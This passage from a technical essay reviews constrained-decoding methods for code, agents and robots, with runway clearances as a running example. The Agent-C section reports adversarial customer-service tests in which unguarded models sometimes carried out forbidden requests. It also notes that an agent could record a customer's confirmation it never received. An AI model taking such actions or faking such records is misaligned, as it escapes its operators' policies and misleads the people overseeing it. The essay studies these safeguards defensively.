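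In air traffic control, suppose aircraft A1 is at flight level 150 and the assistant has written "A1, descend flight level". The grammar permits any three digits next, but if the first digit is 2, the instruction will tell A1 to descend to a level above its current one. A checker can mask the 2 only if it works out what the finished instruction could mean.

ChopChop, the framework built by Nagy and colleagues, does this with syntax trees. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a text fit together, so the tree for "1+2" has a plus sign at the top and a number on each branch. Whenever the model proposes a token, ChopChop performs four steps:

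1. It splits the text into symbols in every way that a continuation might require. In "1+2", the 2 may be a finished number or the start of a longer one.
2. It uses derivatives to build a description of all the syntax trees that the text could still become.
3. It applies pruners, functions written by the user, that remove trees which break a rule. For the odd-number task, one pruner removes even numbers and another removes odd totals.
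4. It tests whether any tree is left. If none is, it rejects the token.

There are usually infinitely many trees, but a description that refers to itself can cover them all. For example, "a sum is either a number or a sum plus a number" describes every possible sum. The pruners transform a short description like this without listing the trees.

Nagy and colleagues also wrote pruners that enforce the type rules of a subset of the programming language TypeScript. These rules prevent a program from, for example, using text where it needs a number. No pruner of this kind can remove exactly the programs that break the type rules, because the set that remains has no finite description of the required form. They chose to keep every program that follows the rules and tolerate some that break them, so their checker is complete but not sound.

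The tests covered three small code models from 2023 on 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures, or 360 runs per model. With the type rules, the number of programs that compiled rose from 214 to 274 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from 308 to 339 for CodeLlama-7B and from 259 to 319 for CodeLlama-13B. A grammar without type rules reduced all three counts, probably because it covered only part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. All of these counts may include programs that compile but do the wrong thing.

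Some runs failed because the model's earlier code, though legal, led it toward code that the rules forbade. In one program, generated with only the grammar enforced, CodeLlama-7B declared a variable as a constant and wrote code to change it several lines later. A type checker allows the declaration, because many legal programs begin that way, but blocks the change. Models blocked like this often could not recover, and produced legal but useless text, such as blanks and comments, or calculations nested so deeply that the checker ran out of time. A legal continuation always existed, but the model gave it little probability.

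ChopChop tests a token only when the model proposes it. If the token fails, the program removes it and draws another. For TypeScript, 96.4 per cent of the tokens produced passed at the first attempt. ChopChop still added an average of 49 to 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. CodeLlama-13B alone took 81 milliseconds per token on the same hardware.

### When a solver cannot decide

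Some rules depend on values that the program has to track through the text. In the programming language C, for example, dividing by a variable is safe only if earlier lines ensure that it is not zero. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) write in *AGDECODE* that describing every possible value as a separate kind of tree would make ChopChop's descriptions unmanageably large. Their system instead uses a solver for such checks, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas.

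AGDecode attaches facts to each part of the syntax tree, such as a variable's type or the conditions under which a line runs. The tree contains placeholders for code the model has not yet written. AGDecode translates the tree, its facts and the rules into formulas, and the solver tests whether some way of filling the placeholders satisfies them all. In one example, the model had begun a function with a check that stops the program if the list `arr` does not exist. AGDecode then permitted the opening bracket that reads an item from the list, but rejected it when the researchers deleted the check.

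A solver may find that a completion exists, prove that none exists, or run out of time. In the last case AGDecode can do one of two things:

- In conservative mode, it rejects the token. No unproven token gets through, but the system may block a legal output, so the checker becomes incomplete.
- In speculative mode, it accepts the token provisionally and tests the longer text again at later steps. The model keeps writing, but the text so far may already be beyond repair.

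Maghera and colleagues also prove that when an ideal solver finds no completion, none exists. They call part of this result soundness, although it is completeness under Nagy and colleagues' definitions.

The evaluation of AGDecode used CodeLlama-13B on 77 C programming tasks, with only the speculative mode and a limit of five seconds per check. The solver took a median of one to two milliseconds to reject a bad token and 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, depending on the temperature, to confirm a good one. Between 21.7 and 25.4 per cent of all checks timed out. Since the system accepted timed-out tokens as well as confirmed ones, these figures imply that 35 to 45 per cent of accepted tokens were unverified when the system accepted them.

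The time a check took depended more on whether the model was partway through an expression than on the length of the program. After `arr[i`, the solver had to account for every expression that begins with the letter i, including longer variable names and calculations. Once the model had finished the expression, the check became easy. The researchers therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement when checking every token is too slow.

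They illustrate the effect on safety with individual programs but do not report how often outputs were safe. Their prototype could not go back and replace tokens when a later check failed. It did not fully model the computer's memory, so it could not guarantee memory safety in general.

For an assistant that drafts clearances, provisional acceptance is tolerable only while the draft stays in memory, and the program must withhold the draft if the last check fails or times out. Delays would matter too, since ten tokens would take 11 to 20 seconds at the median time for a confirmed check. Even the slowest model in Ghazanfari and colleagues' air traffic study typically produced a whole reply in under two seconds. Rules about clearances may be much easier to solve than rules about C programs, but that would need measuring.

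### The speed of grammar checkers

Checking tokens against a large grammar can also be slow. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) tested XGrammar2 with three models whose vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens. The outputs were in two data formats, JSON and XML, and two programming languages, C++ and Bython, a variant of Python that marks blocks with braces.

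They then added their own method, CFGzip, which sorts the vocabulary into groups before generation starts. Two tokens, such as two ordinary variable names, belong to the same group if swapping one for the other never changes whether a text obeys the grammar. The engine tests one token from each group and applies the result to the rest. For Bython, this reduced the vocabulary to about 2,000 groups or fewer. The outputs are identical to those of XGrammar2 alone, because grouping changes only the number of tests.

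The table shows the mean time in seconds per Bython output, including the model's computation. Servers often process several requests together in a batch, and the second column shows the batch size.

| Model | Requests per batch | No constraint | XGrammar2 | XGrammar2 with CFGzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 1.39 | 12.55 | 1.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | 0.25 | 44.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 0.24 | over 24 hours for the test | 0.50 |
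| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 2.34 | 19.50 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 0.45 | 97.07 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 0.45 | over 24 hours for the test | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 2.67 | 19.52 | 3.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 1.50 | over 24 hours for the test | 1.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 1.82 | over 24 hours for the test | 2.11 |

Batching makes the problem worse because every request waits for the slowest mask in its batch. XGrammar2 alone failed to finish four of the nine Bython tests within Sullivan and Koller's 24-hour limit for each test.

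These figures come from a complex grammar. For JSON, with one request at a time, XGrammar2 alone added only 5 to 19 per cent to the total time. A grammar for radio phraseology would probably be closer to JSON than to a programming language, so speed may not be an obstacle. CFGzip is of little use for a simple grammar that a system uses only once, because sorting the vocabulary takes more time than it saves.

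### Outputs cut off at a length limit

Masking raised the share of Bython outputs with correct syntax from 6.7 to 52.1 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, from 2.2 to 43.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 13.0 to 72.0 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Even 72 per cent looks low, because a grammar checker is supposed to make syntax errors impossible.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the shortfall to their limit of 500 tokens per output. At each step, the checker guarantees only that the text so far can be completed into a valid output, so an output cut off at token 500 may lack its closing braces and fail the syntax test. In a few cases, masking reduced the score. For example, Qwen3-4B produced correct JSON in all of its unconstrained outputs but in only 96.9 per cent of its constrained ones.

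The constrained scores for C++, which ranged from 49.6 to 90.4 per cent, probably have a second cause. The researchers tested syntax by compiling the programs, and a compiler also rejects errors that a context-free grammar cannot exclude, such as undeclared variables.

Truncation is more dangerous when the shortened text is itself a valid instruction. Suppose the assistant is writing "A1, taxi to runway 22, hold short of runway 27", and the limit cuts it off after "runway 22". The remaining words form a valid taxi instruction, so a grammar check would pass them, but they omit the restriction that keeps A1 off runway 27. The program should therefore release a draft only if the model has produced the end-of-text token, and treat every other draft as a failure.

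A checker can also take the token limit into account. For a finite automaton, a program can calculate the fewest tokens needed to reach a legal ending from each state. The checker then masks any token that would leave too few tokens to finish. This prevents truncation as long as at least one legal output fits within the limit, although the model may have to end with a legal instruction that does not suit the situation. Raising the limit is simpler and would be enough for most short radio calls, but not for a model that keeps adding permitted blanks.

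### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models fill many positions at once rather than writing from left to right. Over several rounds, they keep some of the results and redraw the others. Masking each position separately can therefore allow an illegal sequence. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) shows this with a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are legal, so each position can hold a full stop, but drawing both positions at once can produce "..". The paper's method uses a finite automaton to calculate the probabilities of whole legal sequences, and draws one of those sequences in each round. In a test on 200 function-calling tasks with the model Dream-7B, this raised accuracy from 67.5 to 79.2 per cent and added 4 per cent to the running time. The method does not cover context-free grammars.

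## Rules that depend on past events and the current situation

Whether "A1, cleared for take-off" is legal depends on whether B2 is on runway 22, so a checker can't rely on the phraseology alone. It also needs the trace and a state estimate (the system's current estimate of facts such as which aircraft is on which runway).

### Where the last legal completion disappears

Suppose there are three approved phrases for A1: "hold position", "cleared for take-off" and "cleared to Oakland". "Cleared to Oakland" approves A1's route but does not permit it to take off. The table shows which endings remain legal as the model writes.

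| Text so far | Legal endings if the runway is free | Legal endings if B2 is on the runway |
|---|---|---|
| A1, | "hold position", "cleared for take-off", "cleared to Oakland" | "hold position", "cleared to Oakland" |
| A1, cleared | "for take-off", "to Oakland" | "to Oakland" |
| A1, cleared for | "take-off" | none |

While B2 is on the runway, no legal completion remains after "for". The checker therefore permits "cleared", which can still lead to the route clearance, but masks "for".

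The trace changes the mask in the same way. The checker must mask "climb" and "descend" until the trace contains A1's readback of an instruction to climb.

For a single radio call, the checker can look up these facts once, before the first token, and treat them as fixed while the model writes. A plan with several actions is harder to check because each action changes the situation for the next one.

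### Checking an agent's calls against the trace

An agent is a language model that acts through tool calls, structured requests that a program carries out, such as looking up an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the sequence of these calls. Its trace records each call's name, arguments and result, along with relevant facts from the stored data at the time of the call.

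The rule language has five basic forms, where P and Q are tools and c and d are conditions:

- Before(P, c, Q, d): if the agent calls P and c holds, it must have called Q earlier in a way that satisfies d.
- After(P, c, Q, d): if the agent calls P and c holds, it must call Q later in a way that satisfies d.
- Seq(P, c, Q, d): the agent must call P and later Q, with both conditions satisfied.
- Forall(P, c): every call of P satisfies c.
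- Exists(P, c): at least one call of P satisfies c.

One rule for an online shop lets the agent fetch an order's details only after looking up the customer by email. The lookup must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. The list of earlier calls shows whether a lookup took place, but Agent-C has to query the shop's database to find out who owns the order.

Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. If T(t) is the tool that the agent calls at time t, a Before rule becomes:

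∀t: (T(t) = P ∧ c) → ∃t′ < t: (T(t′) = Q ∧ d)

It also writes the trace, including the proposed call, as a formula. A solver tests whether any future sequence of calls could satisfy both the trace and the rules. This is the test for a completable prefix, applied to calls instead of tokens. The solver may assume any future events, however unlikely. In air traffic control, it could accept an instruction because a later readback would make the trace legal, even if the pilot never answers.

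An After rule does not block the first call, because the second may still follow. Agent-C checks for the second call when the model tries to end the session. If that call is still missing, the session ends with an error marker. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends without this marker obeys the rules.

With models whose token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

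1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time, in a format that a grammar enforces. Agent-C checks the type of each argument, for example that a quantity is a number. If the type is wrong, Agent-C deletes that argument and the model tries again.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the database and runs the solver.
4. If the solver confirms that the call is legal, the program carries it out. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call and the model tries again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.

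Agent-C therefore checks the order of calls only in step 3, after the model has written a whole call. This is safe because a call has no effect until the program executes it. Agent-C discards any call that the solver does not confirm within two minutes, just as AGDecode discards unconfirmed tokens in conservative mode.

Companies that offer closed models do not usually reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so Agent-C uses a coarser method for these models. The model writes a whole call, and if Agent-C rejects it, the model receives the full prompt again and writes another. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model. On the retail tasks described below, the coarser method discarded an average of 257 tokens per run, compared with 18 for the finer one. The agent completed 36.5 per cent of the tasks with the coarser method and 42.1 per cent with the finer one.

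If the model uses up its retries without producing a legal call, Agent-C inserts a call to `emit_error`, a tool that only records a message for the model to see on its next turn. The model may then try another approach or pass the customer to a human. Doing nothing is a safe response to a disputed refund, but a pilot about to land on an occupied runway needs an instruction.

### Results in retail and airline booking

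Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. τ-bench contains 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging an item, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The researchers added 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order.

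They compared Agent-C with two other safeguards. AgentSpec also uses formal rules and rejects calls that break them, while DynaGuard is a second language model that judges each call against the written policy. In the table, conformance is the percentage of ordinary tasks in which the agent obeyed the policy. Utility is the percentage in which it obeyed the policy and also completed the task.

| Model | Safeguard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
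|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

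Across all tasks, including the adversarial ones, conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. In the paper's summary, utility also rose, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. Averaging the ordinary tasks in the table gives lower utility but similar gains, from 66.1 to 69.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent for GPT-5.

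Some of the gain in utility may come from how utility is defined, because a task completed in breach of the policy does not count. But rejecting a call can also help an agent complete its task. In one case, Qwen3-8B tried to fetch an order before identifying the customer. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then identified the customer and finished the exchange.

The perfect conformance scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Kamath and colleagues checked each trace after the run, apparently against the same policies that Agent-C had enforced. If so, the method guarantees a score of 100 per cent. That score would show that the program works as designed, but not that the formulas capture everything in the written policy. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) deliberately uses one temporal-logic specification both to score finished traces and to control tool calls, so its scores have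 the same limitation if they are used as evidence of safety.

The adversarial tasks are a partly separate test. The researchers listed the malicious actions for each task by hand, but the paper's definition of harm also requires a breach of the policy. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of the retail attacks and GPT-5 in 3.9 per cent. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any attack.

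AgentSpec's errors show why the state estimate matters. In one adversarial task, an agent protected by AgentSpec correctly identified the customer but tried to open another customer's order. The calls were in the right sequence, and only a database query could show that the order belonged to someone else. Agent-C queried the database and rejected the call.

Agent-C's trace can also show a confirmation that the customer never gave. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before an agent changes an order, and the agent records it by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The rule checks only that this call took place. An assistant that recorded A1's readbacks itself could likewise satisfy the readback rule without a readback, so a separate program should record them from the radio.

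Finally, Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the stored data while the agent works. This is reasonable for a test database, but B2 can enter the runway without any action by the assistant.

### Predicting where a robot's action leads

To check a robot's next action, a program must know where that action will take the robot. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies constrained decoding to models that steer robots through buildings. Given camera images and a request such as "find a mug", these models score each available action, such as moving forward or turning, as a language model scores tokens.

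SafeDec predicts the robot's next position x̂(i) for every action a(i), using its current position x and a motion model f:

x̂(i) = f(x, a(i))

The motion model ignores inertia and treats the robot as a unicycle, which moves in the direction it faces and can turn on the spot. SafeDec adds the predicted position to the robot's path and checks the extended path against a formula φ in signal temporal logic.

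Hard masking changes the score z(i) of each action as follows:

z′(i) = −∞ if the predicted path violates φ, and z(i) otherwise

Soft reweighting instead uses r(i), the margin by which the predicted path satisfies or violates the formula:

z′(i) = z(i) + β · exp(α · r(i))

The margin is positive if the path obeys the rule and negative if the path breaks it. The settings α and β determine how strongly the margin affects the score.

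In an invented example, the model gives "forward" a score of 2 and "turn" a score of 1, so it moves forward with a probability of 73 per cent. Moving forward would take the robot 0.2 metres into a forbidden zone, while turning would leave it 0.5 metres outside. Hard masking reduces the probability of moving forward to zero, and soft reweighting with α = 1 and β = 2 reduces it to 34 per cent.

Kapoor and colleagues leave forbidden actions possible under soft reweighting because the motion model may be wrong. An action that appears slightly unsafe may be safe, and the robot might need it to recover from an earlier error. But this also means the robot sometimes enters the forbidden zone.

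Both methods check the predicted path only as far as the action under consideration, and do not test whether the robot can continue legally afterwards. A robot that can stop and turn on the spot always has a legal next action under a rule such as "stay out of this zone". An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so a checker for aircraft would have to reject an action early enough to leave room for an escape.

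### Hard masking compared with filtering

Kapoor and colleagues tested four rules in simulated homes:

- Avoidance: the robot stays out of every forbidden zone.
- Ordering: it does not enter one zone before it has visited another.
- No return: once it leaves a certain zone, it does not go back.
- Geofence: it stays inside the permitted zones.

SafeDec was compared with filtering, where the model first chooses an action without constraints. If a program predicts that this action will break the rule, it substitutes a default action, such as turning on the spot. Filtering resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, safe controller can take over from a more capable one.

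The table shows results for three navigation models over 200 runs per entry. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is the percentage of runs that obeyed the rule and the second is the percentage that completed the task. Filtering and hard masking obeyed the rule in every run, so their columns show only task success.

| Rule | Model | No constraint | Filtering | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
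|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 72.0 | 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoidance | Flare | 75.5 / 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoidance | PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Ordering | SPOC | 76.0 / 80.0 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 91.0 / 75.0 |
| Ordering | Flare | 72.0 / 80.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 89.0 / 79.5 |
| Ordering | PoliFormer | 71.0 / 81.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 95.0 / 78.0 |
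| No return | SPOC | 84.0 / 79.5 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 96.0 / 77.5 |
| No return | Flare | 82.0 / 81.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 / 80.0 |
| No return | PoliFormer | 82.0 / 79.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 94.0 / 74.0 |
| Geofence | SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Geofence | Flare | 68.0 / 81.0 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Geofence | PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

Hard masking completed more tasks than filtering in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.0 percentage points. The range stated in the paper's text is 0.5 to 3 points, but its results include gains of 5.0 points for PoliFormer under the ordering and geofence rules. With 200 runs per entry, chance could explain any one of these differences. Their consistent direction is stronger evidence, although the twelve comparisons share the same three models.

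The advantage probably comes from the replacement action. After a rejection, this filter turns the robot on the spot, whereas hard masking lets the model choose among the remaining actions. A filter could instead let the model draw again until it chose a safe action, which for a single action would give exactly the same probabilities as masking. The experiment therefore shows that a crude default action worsens the results, but not that checking an action after the model has chosen it is inherently worse.

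Compared with the unconstrained models, hard masking reduced task success by 1.0 to 13.5 points. Soft reweighting usually preserved more of that success, but broke the rule in 4 to 20 per cent of runs.

The perfect scores come from a test in which the robot moves as the model predicts. In another test, Kapoor and colleagues added random errors to each movement, typically 1 centimetre for a forward step (about 5 per cent of a normal step) and 1 degree for a turn (about 3.3 per cent of a normal turn). They describe the resulting drop in obedience as relatively small and show it only in a chart. The test does not cover systematic errors, such as a wheel that always slips to the left.

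Another test of SafeDec used rules about fragile and dangerous objects, on a benchmark with its own measure of safety violations. SafeVLA, one of the models in this test, had already been trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour.

| Model and method | Safety cost (lower is better) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.205 | 86.5 |
| SafeVLA with hard masking | 0.015 | 82.0 |
| SafeVLA with soft reweighting | 0.060 | 86.0 |
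| Flare | 0.192 | 82.0 |
| Flare with hard masking | 0.115 | 84.0 |
| Flare with soft reweighting | 0.155 | 79.0 |

Hard masking reduced the safety cost by 93 per cent for SafeVLA but only 40 per cent for Flare, and violations remained in both cases. The earlier scores of 100 per cent measured compliance with the same formulas that SafeDec enforced. Here, the benchmark had its own definition of a violation, which the researchers wrote formulas to approximate. Any mismatch between the formulas and that definition could leave violations that the mask does not prevent.

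### Estimating the chance of a legal ending

A hard mask permits every token that has some legal continuation, even if the model is very unlikely to write that continuation. Suppose A1 can't be cleared for take-off because B2 is on the runway, and the model has written "A1,". The model gives "cleared" a probability of 0.50 and "hold" 0.20, and the checker masks everything else, which raises "cleared" to 71 per cent after rescaling. If the model chooses "cleared", the mask then forces "to Oakland", although the model may have given "for take-off" a higher probability, and the output is a legal route clearance that nobody asked for.

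Ctrl-G, a method that Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, build on, also considers how likely each token is to lead to a legal ending:

new probability of a token ∝ model's probability of the token × chance of a legal ending after it

Suppose the chance of a legal ending is 2 per cent after "cleared" and 95 per cent after "hold". Multiplying each chance by the model's probability for that token gives 0.01 and 0.19, so "hold" has a probability of 95 per cent after rescaling. A token with no legal ending still has a probability of zero, as with a mask.

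Calculating the exact chance would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. Ctrl-G instead trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a new hidden state and produces a token, both according to fixed probabilities.

A finite automaton represents the rule. Ctrl-G calculates L(k, h, s), the chance of a legal ending when k tokens remain, the hidden state is h and the automaton is in state s. It starts from the end of the text, where L(0, h, s) is 1 if s is a legal final state and 0 otherwise. It then works backwards:

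L(k, h, s) = Σ_h′ P(h′ | h) Σ_v P(v | h′) · L(k − 1, h′, next(s, v))

Here v is a possible token and next(s, v) is the automaton's state after reading v in state s. If the automaton has no transition for v, the term for v is zero. The amount of computation grows with the length of the text, the size of the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states.

An inaccurate hidden Markov model can make Ctrl-G more likely to produce a poor legal output, but it does not make an illegal one possible, because the automaton determines which tokens have zero probability.

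### Separating the form of a plan from the order of its actions

The calculation becomes too large when the automaton must also track the state of the world. A household robot's plan has to follow a data format, and each action has to be possible when the robot reaches it. For example, the robot can put a plate into a dishwasher only if it is holding the plate and the dishwasher is open. The automaton must therefore track the position in the text, the robot's location, what each hand holds and the condition of every relevant object.

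An automaton that combines all of this needs a state for every combination. Yidou-Weng and colleagues calculate that, for a typical task in the VirtualHome simulator, this automaton would have 350 million states and Ctrl-G would need 107 terabytes of memory.

Their system, Meta-Ctrl, uses two automata instead. One reads tokens and enforces the format, while the other reads whole actions, such as "open dishwasher", and enforces their order. A parser connects them by turning each finished block of tokens into an action. Together, the automata have about 57,000 states, and the calculation needs 1.6 gigabytes.

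While the model is partway through an action, Meta-Ctrl considers each action a that the text could become. The chance of a legal ending is the sum, over all these actions, of three factors multiplied together:

Σ_a P(the text becomes a) · P(the format is legal, given a) · P(the remaining actions are legal after a)

This split is exact if each sequence of actions corresponds to only one sequence of tokens. Meta-Ctrl ensures this by allowing only one standard way to divide the text into tokens. The probabilities are still approximate estimates from hidden Markov models.

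In one example, the language model alone tries to put dishes into a closed dishwasher. Meta-Ctrl blocks that action until the dishwasher is open, so the model opens it first. The automaton for actions also contains the goal, which normally prevents the model from ending the plan too early.

### Which parts of Meta-Ctrl improved the plans

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested these methods on VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, another household simulator. Some tasks required a list of actions and others a list of intermediate goals. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the percentage of plans that reached the goal, followed by the percentage that ran without an error.

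| Method | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome goals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3 / 23.6 | 48.8 / 58.0 | 10 / 16 | 22 / 29 |
| Mask for the format only | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.0 / 96.0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 31 |
| Search through the automaton, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 72.5 / 79.0 | 31 / 77 | 52 / 64 |
| Mask for format and action order | 81.7 / 87.5 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 33 / 85 | 38 / 51 |
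| Meta-Ctrl with an untrained estimate | 90.7 / 97.7 | 88.4 / 93.2 | 36 / 89 | 41 / 59 |
| Meta-Ctrl with a trained estimate | 90.4 / 97.7 | 89.9 / 93.5 | 34 / 89 | 36 / 66 |

When masking enforced only the format, nearly all the plans in VirtualHome ran, but almost none succeeded. When asked to turn on a light, the model produced a plan that only stated that the person was next to the light. The simulator accepted the plan because this statement was correctly written and already true, but the light stayed off.

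Much of the improvement came from the automata. Searching them without a language model reached the goal in 83.8 per cent of the VirtualHome action tasks and outperformed Meta-Ctrl on the BEHAVIOR goal tasks. On the VirtualHome action tasks, Meta-Ctrl raised the scores of two newer models, Qwen3-8B from 50.8 to 90.7 per cent and Gemma-3-12B from 47.5 to 89.4 per cent. All three models ended with similar scores, which also suggests that the automata produced most of the improvement.

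The estimate of a legal ending improved on simple masking by nine points on the VirtualHome action tasks, but by little or nothing on the goal tasks. Training the estimate on the language model's own outputs made little difference. The researchers attribute this to actions that are rare but sometimes necessary. "Sleep" and "plug in" never appeared in about 100 million sampled tokens, so the trained estimate assigned them almost no chance. Emergency instructions are also rare in ordinary radio traffic, so a trained estimate could discourage them too.

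Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran three tasks 20 times each on a real robot arm. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans were valid, compared with 3 of 60 from the unconstrained model. The arm completed the task in 51 of the 60 runs and failed in the other 9 because it misidentified an object or did not carry out the movement correctly. The automaton starts from what the cameras appear to show, so a valid plan can still be wrong if the real situation is different.

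Meta-Ctrl generated tokens about as fast as the unconstrained model, but building the automata took a median of about three seconds per task. That delay is acceptable for a household plan but slow for a radio call.

If no plan satisfies the automaton for actions, Meta-Ctrl drops it and enforces only the format. This can happen even when the task is possible, because the rules may be too strict. On BEHAVIOR, the rules about what each object can do rejected 17 per cent of the benchmark's own correct plans. The fallback lets a household simulation continue, but an assistant that used it at runway 22 could issue a correctly worded take-off clearance while B2 was still on the runway.

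## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

Constrained decoding gives a conditional guarantee. No instruction that the system issues breaks the procedure, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The specification captures the procedure.
2. The state estimate is right.
3. The decoding checker is sound.
4. Generation finishes, so every draft that the system releases ends with the end-of-text token.

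If only the specification is wrong, the issued instructions still satisfy it, but they may violate the procedure that its author meant to express. Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee is only that issued instructions follow the rules. The system may still issue nothing, or issue a permitted instruction that is not the right one.

### How each condition can fail at runway 22

Suppose runway 22 is empty and B2 is one kilometre from landing on it. The runway rule forbids a take-off clearance only when the runway is occupied, so the mask permits "A1, runway 22, cleared for take-off", and A1 moves onto the runway in front of B2. The masking worked correctly, but the rule's author forgot to cover approaching aircraft, as can also happen with the exceptions and corrections described earlier.

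If B2 has stopped on the runway but the surveillance system has lost track of it and lists the runway as free, the checker applies a correct rule to a false fact and permits the clearance. The state estimate can also be true when the checker reads it and false when the pilot hears the instruction. If B2 taxis onto the runway while the assistant is still writing, a checker that looked up the runway before the first token will miss it. A second lookup just before release shortens this gap but does not eliminate it. In the test of SafeDec described earlier, small random errors in a robot's movements made it break its rules more often.

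A faulty checker can let the forbidden clearance through even if the rule and the runway picture are both correct. For example, the model's vocabulary may contain "take-off" as one token and also "take" and "-off" as separate tokens. If the checker masks only the single token, the assistant can still write the clearance using the other two.

Finally, if the system releases unfinished drafts, a token limit can cut off a restriction such as "hold short of runway 27".

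The guarantee is only as reliable as the parts it depends on. Suppose, hypothetically, that surveillance lists an occupied runway as free in one case in 10,000, and that the model would draft a take-off clearance in half of those cases. The assistant would then clear an aircraft to take off from an occupied runway once in every 20,000 cases where the runway is occupied, even if the mask works perfectly. The mask still has an advantage over a prompt, because engineers can test and improve the surveillance system separately from the language model.

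### Errors in decoding engines

Operators usually compute the mask with an existing engine, and these engines contain errors. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested several engines on JSON Schema, a standard language for describing which fields and values a JSON record may contain. They call an engine over-constrained if it blocks a record the schema permits, and under-constrained if it allows a record the schema forbids.

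The official JSON Schema test suite covers 45 feature categories and supplies valid and invalid records for each. The table shows the number of categories in which each type of failure occurred at least once.

| Engine | Could not compile the schema | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| Llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

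A compilation failure is the least dangerous of the three, because the operator learns of it before the model writes anything. An over-constrained engine is an incomplete checker and carries the risk described earlier. Under-constraint is the most dangerous for clearances, because the engine accepts the schema but fails to enforce part of it. XGrammar compiled nearly everything but allowed invalid records in 38 categories. Geng and colleagues regard permissiveness as a legitimate strategy if the developers are open about it, since the model may produce valid output anyway. But an operator who chose masking because prompts were unreliable would gain little from a permissive engine.

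The researchers also had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, write one record for each of several thousand real schemas. On a set of difficult schemas from GitHub, the output was valid for 69 per cent of the schemas that Guidance accepted and 41 per cent of those that XGrammar accepted. OpenAI's engine, with a different model, accepted only 9 per cent of the schemas but produced valid output for all of those. Some of the failures were timeouts rather than invalid records.

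Park and colleagues found other errors in existing engines when they compared them with their own lookup-table engine. They wrote five programs in each of three languages and fed them to the engines token by token, checking whether the mask permitted the next token. SynCode blocked valid tokens in the Go programs with all three vocabularies tested, probably because it looks ahead only a fixed number of grammar symbols. XGrammar could not compile the Java grammar, and it crashed or entered an endless loop on Python and Go.

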